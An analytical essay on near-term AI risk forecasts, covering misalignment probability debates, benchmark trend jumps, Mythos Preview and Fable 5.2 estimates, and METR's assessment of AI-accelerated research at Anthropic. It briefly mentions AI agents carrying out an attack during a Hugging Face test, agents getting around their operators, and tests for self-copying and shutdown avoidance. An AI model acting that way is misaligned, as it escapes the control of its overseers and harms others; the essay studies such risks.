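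They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. That research could settle the question is a good reason to do more of it, but doesn't by itself make the current probability of misalignment low. Before the measurements, 2% was a sensible estimate for the asteroid, and someone could put catastrophic misalignment at 2% or 20% for the same kind of reason.

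Defences can improve too. Spam filters and browser warnings stop many phishing emails, whether a person or an AI wrote them, and a company can use AI to find weaknesses in its own software before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in a May 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), that for years automated tools have been better than people at finding some software flaws. Anyone could download these tools for free, and they became a standard part of defence because defenders know their own systems best.

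There are also many steps between a dangerous ability and hundreds of millions of deaths. An AI that explains how to make a pathogen doesn't supply the materials, equipment or practical skill. A cyberattack that cut off electricity in several countries could kill many people. To kill a tenth of humanity, it would have to keep the power off in much of the world while every attempt at repair and relief failed. These extra steps are probably the best reason for LEAP's experts to give a small disaster a probability of about 15% and an enormous one less than 1%.

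The May 2026 essay concedes that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company or wait for a regulator. The case for calm about misuse therefore depends on defenders keeping up. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this to go smoothly by default. They say that models anyone can download are at most months behind the best private ones, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They want governments to spend heavily on protecting them, so the reassuring outcome depends partly on policies that governments have been slow to adopt.

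The July attack on Hugging Face came two months later and fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view only in part. They had written in 2025 that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not while companies develop it. This attack happened during a test, before any deployment. But Hugging Face detected it without OpenAI's help, which supports the argument that defences outside the AI company matter.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the effects of advanced AI, disputes the premises more broadly in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that people can keep it safe by control alone, without giving it the right goals. The comparison with electricity is weakest on the last of these. Generators never tried to get around their operators, so the history of such technologies may not be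 much of a guide to agents that do.

### Why debate hardly narrows the gap

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to see whether they could persuade each other. They spent eight weeks on reading, written discussion and video calls, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven participants were concerned about AI, all of them experts in the field. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

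Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction or a collapse that leaves either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of this small change was unrelated to the debate, as three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

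The groups understood each other's arguments, and they agreed on more than those numbers alone would show. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of work. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a wider set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. They disagreed mostly about timing. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

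The two groups' dates reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group gave more weight to such arguments and to the extinction of large animals when humans reached their continents. Neither starting point gives an obvious probability for the next five years. If the concerned group's 20% were spread evenly from 2023 to 2100, it would be about 1.4% for any five-year period, close to LEAP's figure for rapid progress. However, this group would presumably put more of the risk around the 2040s.

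The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, and years of progress without one would reassure the concerned group. On average, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of concerned and sceptical participants by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

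An example from Rosenberg and colleagues shows why even a good question changes a forecast so little. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and finds a question with a 20% chance of a worrying answer. That answer would raise the estimate to 3.37%, and the reassuring answer would lower it to 0.41%. The average, weighted by the chance of each answer, must still be 1%, because someone who expects to become more worried should already be more worried. The worrying answer would more than triple the sceptic's estimate but leave it far below 20%.

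The sceptics said they would respond more to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour than to theory. The Hugging Face attack was such a demonstration, but the agents didn't show that they could survive on their own or resist being shut down, so it resolves only part of the question the sceptics had chosen. Some sceptics already thought the risk was too high by their own estimates. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

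## How often a new model jumps ahead of the trend

The first of Dickens's four doubts was that the next model might score well above the trend. METR assumed that none would when it set its six-month bound. Enough frontier models now have comparable scores to show how often this has happened.

To measure a jump, take a model's ECI score C, subtract the score T that the trend line gives for its release date, and divide by the line's yearly rise r:

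months ahead = 12 × (C − T) / r.

Epoch AI fits two trend lines to models that set a record when they came out. The older line runs from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and rises by about 6 points a year. The newer line starts in September 2024 with OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It rises by about 14 points a year, or about 3.5 every three months. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026, when the newer line stood at 160.1, so it was 1.3 months ahead of the trend.

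These releases set records after GPT-4, which scored 126.2. The last column uses the older trend line up to o1-mini and the newer one after that.

| Release | Date | ECI | Gain over row above | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Feb 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 | −5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Apr 2024 | 127.6 | 1.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 | −3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 | −2.1 |
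| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | +7.6 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | +1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | +1.2 |
| o3-pro | Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 | −1.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 | +0.1 |
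| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 | +1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | By Sep 2026 | 169 | 6.5 | about +3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 2026 | 174 | 5 | +5.2 |

Two of the 19 models, o1-mini and Fable 5.2, beat the trend by three months or more. GPT-6 Astra is a borderline case that depends on its exact release date. GPT-4 may have been the biggest jump of all, but Epoch's data start in 2023, so there is no earlier trend to compare it with. A June 2023 version of its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scores 13 points lower than GPT-4, a gap of about two years of progress at the older rate.

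This method slightly understates the jumps, because Epoch fitted the newer line to 13 of these models, and a fitted line runs close to the points used to fit it. A fairer test is to refit the line before each release using only the earlier record-setters. From GPT-5 to Fable 5, the largest jump is then GPT-5.5 Pro's, at 2.3 points or about two months, so the count stays the same. A three-month jump is also about as big as the possible error in a single score, since Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159 to 165.

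### How the count changes

Other reasonable choices give very different answers:

| Yardstick | Lead required | Jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Newer line, 15 records since September 2024 | 1 month | 5 of 15 |
| Newer line | 3 months | 1 of 15, or 2 with Astra |
| Newer line | 6 months | 0 of 15 |
| Older line, extended | 3 months | 15 of 15 |
| Previous record plus 14 points a year | 3 months | 0 of 15 |
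| Whole generations: GPT-4 to 5 to 6, Claude 3 to 4 to 5 | 3 months | 3 of 4, or 4 with Astra |

Whether a model counts as a jump depends most on the choice of trend line. Extending the older line would make every record since September 2024 count as a jump, although the pace changed only once. A line fitted in September 2024 would have used only five earlier records, which rose by about 2.3 points a year, and would have put o1-mini more than three years ahead of the trend.

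Generations beat the trend more often because each one lasts a year or more, so a change of pace has time to add up. A developer can also jump by catching up to the trend. Anthropic gained nearly four months on the trend from Claude Opus 4 to Fable 5, but Opus 4 was well below the trend line and Fable 5 was only just above it.

A sensible starting estimate is that the next record-setting release has about a one-in-ten chance of jumping ahead of the trend, though two jumps in 19 cases are compatible with anything from 1% to 33%. Models have set new records about seven times a year since September 2024. If each new record has a one-in-ten chance of being a jump, the chance of at least one jump in a given year is roughly even. On that estimate, the next model will probably be on trend, but at least one model will probably jump ahead within two years.

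The jumps have also been small compared with some safety margins. No release in the first table was more than about six points above its trend line, or about five months of progress at the current rate. A jump that large would use up a three-month margin but not a two-year one.

### The change of pace in 2024

Releases that began a steeper trend have mattered more than releases that jumped ahead and left the trend unchanged. The older trend line reaches about 144 when extended to June 2026. Fable 5 scored 162.5, almost 19 points higher, and no single release contributed more than 7 of those points.

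METR's time horizons show a similar change. METR's long-run figure is a doubling every seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year. Its figure for models since 2024 is a doubling every 89 days, or about 17 times a year. The safety argument from trends can therefore fail in two ways. A model can land above the trend line, or the line can become steeper before anyone is sure that it has. The second is harder to spot at the time, because the first model on a steeper line looks just like an outlier.

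### Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026, is the most discussed recent jump. It isn't in the count because Epoch never published a score for it. The evidence for the jump comes from Anthropic's own version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the model's system card (the technical report Anthropic published with it), this version uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's.

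*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the same system card, reports how much steeper Anthropic's trend became. The answer depends on where the steeper part begins:

| Start of the steeper trend | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The second ratio is so high because it is based on a single gain over only 61 days, the time between Opus 4.6 and the announcement of Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the slope would have been about 45 points a year and the ratio just under 3.

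The analysis also includes an estimate, read from Anthropic's graph, that the score rose from about 153 to 161 in 61 days. Eight points is about six months of progress at the earlier rate, so the model was roughly four months ahead. The steeper slope of 67.4 points a year would give a rise of 11 points over those 61 days, but according to the analysis, the graph reading may be off. Mythos Preview counts as a jump on Anthropic's scale with either figure.

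Anthropic's new model probably isn't far ahead of the trend on Epoch's scale. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites an outside estimate of about 161, which may be slightly too high. Epoch's trend line was at 159.5 at the time, so the lead was little more than a month. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version of the scale contains more coding and agent tasks, where the model was strongest. Some of the gain was also catching up, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had been two points below Epoch's line.

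Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which was back on the company's earlier trend. This makes a lasting change of pace less likely but doesn't rule it out, because Opus 4.7 may have been a smaller model. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, so Todd infers that it was about five times larger. An unusually large model makes progress that would have come anyway arrive sooner, and a company can't make its models five times larger every two months. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than help from AI, but kept the details secret.

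### Where the 87 hours came from

The same analysis tried to work out Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon before METR had published one:

1. Progress 4.28 times faster than usual for two months is worth about 8.6 ordinary months.
2. Time horizons had been doubling about every three months, so 8.6 months is 2.86 doublings.
3. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and 12 × 2^2.86 is 87 hours.

METR measured at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, so 87 hours is well outside the interval. This is weaker evidence against the 87-hour figure than it looks, because METR doesn't trust its readings above 16 hours. But METR later used newer, longer tasks to test GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, and measured about a working week, so 87 hours in April was almost certainly too high.

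The mistake is probably in the first step. Using the eight-point gain instead gives about two doublings and a time horizon of about 50 hours. When Epoch AI launched its index, its rule of thumb was that 5 ECI points roughly doubled the time horizon, which gives 36 hours. Todd expected about 40. All three figures are within METR's interval. The starting point was also uncertain, because METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very imprecise.

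Mythos Preview completed two of three research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. The analysis used this result as a check and concluded that the model's horizon was probably above 40 hours. Three tasks are too few to show that, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still complete at least two of three about 16% of the time.

### Fable 5.2 and the models nobody outside has seen

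Claude Fable 5.2 is a better candidate for a real jump, because it appears on Epoch's own scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report its score of 174 and call it "just one data point". Epoch's trend line was at about 168 that day, and the top of its 90% prediction interval was almost exactly 174. If the trend still held, only about one model in twenty should score that high.

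There are two reasons to be cautious about the index. First, Epoch had just changed its statistical method, which moved the index scores of strong models by about one point on average. Second, the index depends on how much Epoch trims scores of 100%, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Epoch trims them slightly because the S-shaped curve behind the index never quite reaches 100%, so a perfect score would otherwise imply unlimited ability. This matters most for the newest models, which get the most perfect scores.

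The jump may also be hard to notice in daily use. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the model no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Opus 5.5 had shared the top score with GPT-6 Astra in October.

Still, GPT-6 Astra had already been about three months ahead of the trend, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 within days. Between 9 June and 9 November the record rose by 11.5 points, or more than 27 points a year, nearly double the trend. A five-month stretch that ends on a record will always look fast, and measuring from GPT-5.5 Pro in April lowers the rate to 22. But one lucky result can't explain high scores at two companies. If the next few record-setters also land five or more points above the trend line, the pace probably changed again in the summer of 2026, as Amodei thinks it did.

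These are all release dates, and the companies had the models earlier. Anthropic's staff were using the unreleased "Model 2" in August, and METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March, at least ten weeks before the public could use a model of that class. At 14 points a year, the trend rises 2.7 points in ten weeks.

A steady lead of this kind means the public sees the companies' internal trend a few months late, but it doesn't produce jumps. A public jump appears when the lead shrinks, for instance because a company stops releasing models for six months and then releases its best one. The record would then rise by about seven points at once, although nothing unusual had happened inside the company. If the lead grew instead, public scores would look normal while the internal models moved further ahead. The insiders who told Axios that their companies' unreleased models are far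 more powerful than the public ones may be describing that situation, but public scores can't show whether they are right.

### Why single tests leap while the index climbs

Jumps on individual tests look much larger. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%, although people could solve every environment in it. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for that model. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

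A steady rise in general ability can cause a leap like this if the test is steep enough. In Epoch AI's formula, going from 1% to 99% on a test takes a gain of 9.2/α points in general ability, where α is the test's slope. Epoch gives the older ARC-AGI test a slope of 0.21, so the climb would take 44 points, or about three years. The record for general ability rose by only about 15 points between March and November. For that gain to explain the leap, ARC-AGI-3 would need a slope of about 0.6, or about 0.35 if the 70.3% result is the fairer one. So either ARC-AGI-3 is much steeper than its predecessor, or something besides general progress helped, such as training on similar puzzles. The setup alone added almost 30 percentage points.

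The Remote Labor Index fits the smooth picture better. It gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best result rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, when Fable 5 scored nearly twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. These figures can be compared with a curve that has a constant slope of 0.13 and starts from Opus 4.8's result:

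| Model | ECI | Curve | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 14% | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 28% | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 43% | 41.3% |

The curve overestimates Astra's score, but it shows how a score can rise from 8% to over 40% in less than six months while the relationship between ability and score stays the same.

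A new model can also improve sharply on one test and barely change on another. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 scored 55% on RiemannBench, a test of research mathematics, up from 43% for Mythos Preview, while its score on DeepSearchQA slipped from 94.4% to 94.2%. DeepSearchQA had almost no room left for improvement, a point that Epoch AI finds benchmarks usually reach within one to three years. Scores are nearly always rising quickly on at least one test, and that test gets the headlines.

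Sudden gains can still be real, because tasks themselves can have thresholds. If an attack on a computer network takes 20 steps and any failure ends it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of attempts. At 97% per step, it succeeds in 54%. An index that averages dozens of tests could show an ordinary year's progress while such attacks became more than four times as likely to succeed. A smooth index is therefore good evidence about the pace of AI research, but weaker evidence that no particular dangerous skill will arrive suddenly.

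### Can anyone say how big a jump is?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that we can't call a release a big leap, because AI has no scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same difference in temperature. For example, a student who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but isn't 50% better.

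Epoch says that its scale is linear, so a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. Lewis replies that this follows from an assumption about the link function, the S-shaped curve that turns benchmark scores into ability. On Epoch's curve, going from 88% to 98% is almost twice the gain of going from 27% to 50%, but on a straight line it is less than half the gain. Epoch's researchers found in a test that a straight line, cut off at the top and bottom, fitted the data about as well as the curve did.

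Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the broad picture. Replacing every ECI score with the model's rank gives almost the same graph, with a correlation of about 0.97. But counting jumps depends on the graph's fine detail, which the choice of curve affects, especially near the top of the tests, where the newest models are.

Release timing also affects these measurements. Lewis imagines that every other company gives up while Anthropic holds a far better model called Claude Cthulhu. On a scale that only ranks models, releasing it all at once moves the frontier up one place, while releasing it as 100 small upgrades moves the frontier up 100 places and looks like an unprecedented burst of progress. A count of jumps has the reverse problem, because the single release would be a huge jump, while the 100 small ones might include none. The base rate therefore depends partly on how companies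 schedule releases, and a company that wanted to avoid alarming anyone could lower it by releasing small upgrades.

Lewis also doubts that progress sped up in 2024. Many new benchmarks came out around then, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. Lewis roughly estimates that these tests separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's tasks also change in kind, from very short software actions to longer projects, so the ECI and the time horizon may agree because they share a flaw. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and the same pattern would appear if progress really had sped up.

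Time horizons also give odd results when read as amounts of ability. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, a gain of 426 minutes. If minutes measured ability directly, that one update would be a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On Epoch's scale, the same update was a gain of five points.

Lewis accepts that tests can usually rank models correctly. A correct ranking is enough for one useful measure of a jump, the time another company takes to match the model, because stretching the scale doesn't change that time.

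| Model | First match from another company | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | 11.5 months |
| o1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4 months |
| GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.4 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | about a week |

By this measure, GPT-4 was by far the biggest jump, and Fable 5.2 was hardly one at all, though it stands out on the index. If the outside estimate for Mythos Preview is right, GPT-5.5 Pro matched that model's general ability in about two weeks. The measure still depends on release dates, and a rival can only match what the public has seen. It also compares a model with its competitors rather than with earlier expectations, so it would miss a summer in which every company sped up together.

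### Jumps in older technologies

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden advances throughout the history of technology. It measured each advance by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled, and generally counted only those of at least ten years. It found ten that clearly exceeded a century and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The first nuclear weapons increased the energy released per kilogram by as much as thousands of years of earlier progress would have. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was so big that nobody built a larger one for about 40 years.

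No language model comes close to this standard, which would require a jump of about 140 ECI points, or ten years of progress at the current rate. Only 64 points separate Fable 5.2 from LLaMA-65B, a leading open model of early 2023. But AI changes far more in a year than nineteenth-century shipbuilding did, so a five-month jump in AI can matter more than its length suggests. The 63 events don't give a base rate, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have had jumps.

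A jump ahead of the trend can come from a new method or from a large increase in size. Nuclear weapons used a new physical process, while the *Great Eastern* was mostly a far bigger version of a ship people already knew how to build. The two clearest candidates for such jumps in AI seem to have similar causes. The reasoning models of 2024 used a new kind of training, and Mythos Preview was probably just much larger. Outsiders can sometimes anticipate a jump in size because a much larger model needs far more chips and electricity, but a new training method can stay secret until the model is released.

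## How soon a model could automate AI research

Jumps in capability have come from new training methods and larger models, and until recently people did nearly all the work behind both. If models take over some of that work, each will help build the next, and the next jump will be larger than the past trend suggests. This acceleration matters more to a short-term forecast than any single jump does. If a developer's pace doubles, a safety margin that was expected to last two years will last one. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict a much larger speedup, with automated research compressing many years of progress into months.

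### The loop and what slows it

A developer can improve its models by training them with more computing power or by finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing power. Finding better algorithms takes researchers to come up with ideas and write code, and computing power to run the experiments that show which ideas work. Better models speed up the human part of this work, so researchers find better algorithms sooner, and those algorithms produce better models.

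Whether this runs away depends on how each round compares with the one before. Call a year's progress at the old pace a step, and suppose the current step takes six months. If every step takes r times as long as the last, with r below 1, all future steps together take

6 / (1 − r) months.

With r at two-thirds, that is 18 months, and with r at 0.9, it is five years. No real process would complete infinitely many steps, but progress would become extremely fast well before the end. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at twice its old pace, and if r is above 1, it slows down again. The current pace is the same in every case, so we can't tell which case we are in by measuring it.

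Several factors push r up. Engineers with AI tools can write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but as O'Shei (2026) points out in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, the experiment still needs time on a cluster of chips. Faster staff therefore create a queue for the hardware. Some experiments are also slow because the idea being tested can't be judged until a long training run is over. Kinniment and colleagues got useless evaluation designs from late-2026 models, which suggests that AI is still poor at work that is hard to check, such as choosing which question to study. Finally, researchers use up the easy ideas first, so each improvement tends to take more work than the last.

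### Fourfold uplift, and then what?

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task. In April 2026 Anthropic asked its technical staff about their uplift from Mythos Preview, and the geometric mean of their answers was about fourfold. The company concluded that its overall progress was less than twice as fast as it would be without AI. It estimated that doubling its pace of progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about fortyfold.

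Ryan Greenblatt found this very hard to believe. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt models progress in algorithms as

L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is how many times faster the staff work and C is how many times more computing power they have for experiments. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to bigger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. With C unchanged, the multiplier on overall progress is

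⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓.

Fourfold uplift makes the first power about 2.15 and the total about 1.75. Twofold progress takes an uplift of about 5.3, nowhere near 40.

Nearly all of the disagreement comes down to the exponent on L. Anthropic has not published its own, but working backwards from fortyfold, and keeping the rest of Greenblatt's formula, gives about 0.25. The table shows how much depends on it:

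| Exponent on labour | Progress with 4x uplift | Progress with 12x uplift | Uplift needed for 2x progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (fits Anthropic's claim) | 1.3x | 1.6x | 39x |
| 0.30 | 1.3x | 1.7x | 21x |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 1.8x | 2.9x | 5.3x |
| 0.70 | 2.1x | 4.1x | 3.7x |

A low exponent means that a company's research is held up mostly by a shortage of chips. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible. Anthropic's implied figure is only a little outside that range, but it leads to a far less alarming conclusion. According to Greenblatt, the AI Futures Project's model implies that twofold progress takes about eightfold uplift, which is much closer to Greenblatt's estimate than to Anthropic's. None of these formulas deserves much trust at fortyfold uplift, because extra labour eventually adds nothing if labour and experiments are poor substitutes for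 each other.

It is also unclear whether the staff were four times as productive in the sense the formula requires. Greenblatt's L is how many times faster people do everything, including thinking and sitting in meetings. An employee who says "this would have taken me four times as long by hand" may be describing a task that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Anthropic's survey was an opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses, and its wording included an example figure that could have influenced the answers. Greenblatt guessed that staff were 1.55 times as productive, which by the same formula would speed up progress by less than a fifth.

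### Asking the staff

Anthropic had relied on its employees' opinions before, when it argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had already done about as well as it could on most of the company's autonomy tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so the survey could not distinguish staff who thought the chance was 45% from those who thought it was zero.

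METR did not think Anthropic's survey of 16 staff was good enough. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, says that five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic also told staff on the survey form that it would use the results to help rule the danger in or out, and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".

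METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of any credible report, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research. Its most important objection to Anthropic's argument was that it covered only full automation, while AI that did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results could speed up progress enormously even if people still chose the direction.

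Other ways of measuring uplift have problems too. The standard reason to distrust self-reports is METR's 2025 trial, in which developers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. When METR (2026) tried to run a newer version, developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI presumably helps most with those tasks, so the result probably underestimates the speed-up. In METR's (2026) May survey of technical workers, the median self-reported speed-up was threefold, but respondents put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

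Counting output is a way to estimate AI's effect on research productivity without relying on opinions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model puts their uplift at 8^0.5, or 2.83, according to a July note from METR (2026). That assumes a line of code is as valuable as before, but AI tends to write longer code, and people now write programs they would once have skipped. If the new code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it is nearly worthless, the eightfold increase falls to 2.7-fold and the uplift to 1.6.

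In a later METR experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people used either Opus 4.6 or its successor Fable 5, assigned at random, to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is a 1.8-fold gain between models released four months apart, on top of whatever Opus 4.6 already contributed. But this task is close to the best case for AI, because a computer can time a script exactly.

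### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

By August, Anthropic estimated that AI was making research nearly twice as fast. Its public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

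The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's method. From 12 August to 29 October, METR kept a team at Anthropic, the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

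METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

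METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life". The pace of progress may therefore have doubled well before full automation, which METR had warned in May was possible.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. That is the most worrying finding, because it bears directly on r, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR at least had a reason to be careful, since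 its reputation depends on getting such judgments right, and Anthropic could not veto this assessment, though it could have vetoed the review in May.

Some experts had expected much less. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calls the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the project and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. The company said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

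### How much of the acceleration AI caused

Cotra runs Greenblatt's kind of calculation in reverse, working back from overall progress to labour uplift. If AI doubled the pace of overall progress, algorithms must be improving two to three times faster, because growth in training compute didn't speed up. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour uplift must be the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold uplift from their internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to this estimate.

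The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because other assumptions fit just as well. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, it multiplied progress by 1.8. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 4.2-fold uplift would be enough for that, so the staff's estimate could be almost three times too high. Alternatively, the staff could be right and the exponent on labour could be about 0.32, close to what Anthropic's much-criticised claim implied in April. With Greenblatt's higher exponent, further uplift would speed up progress a lot, but with the lower one, the company is already running short of computing power for experiments.

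Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that AI's share of the acceleration is 80%. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but experiments also use compute. Researchers who work faster have more ideas to test, so it makes sense for a company to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for this compute brings AI's share below half.

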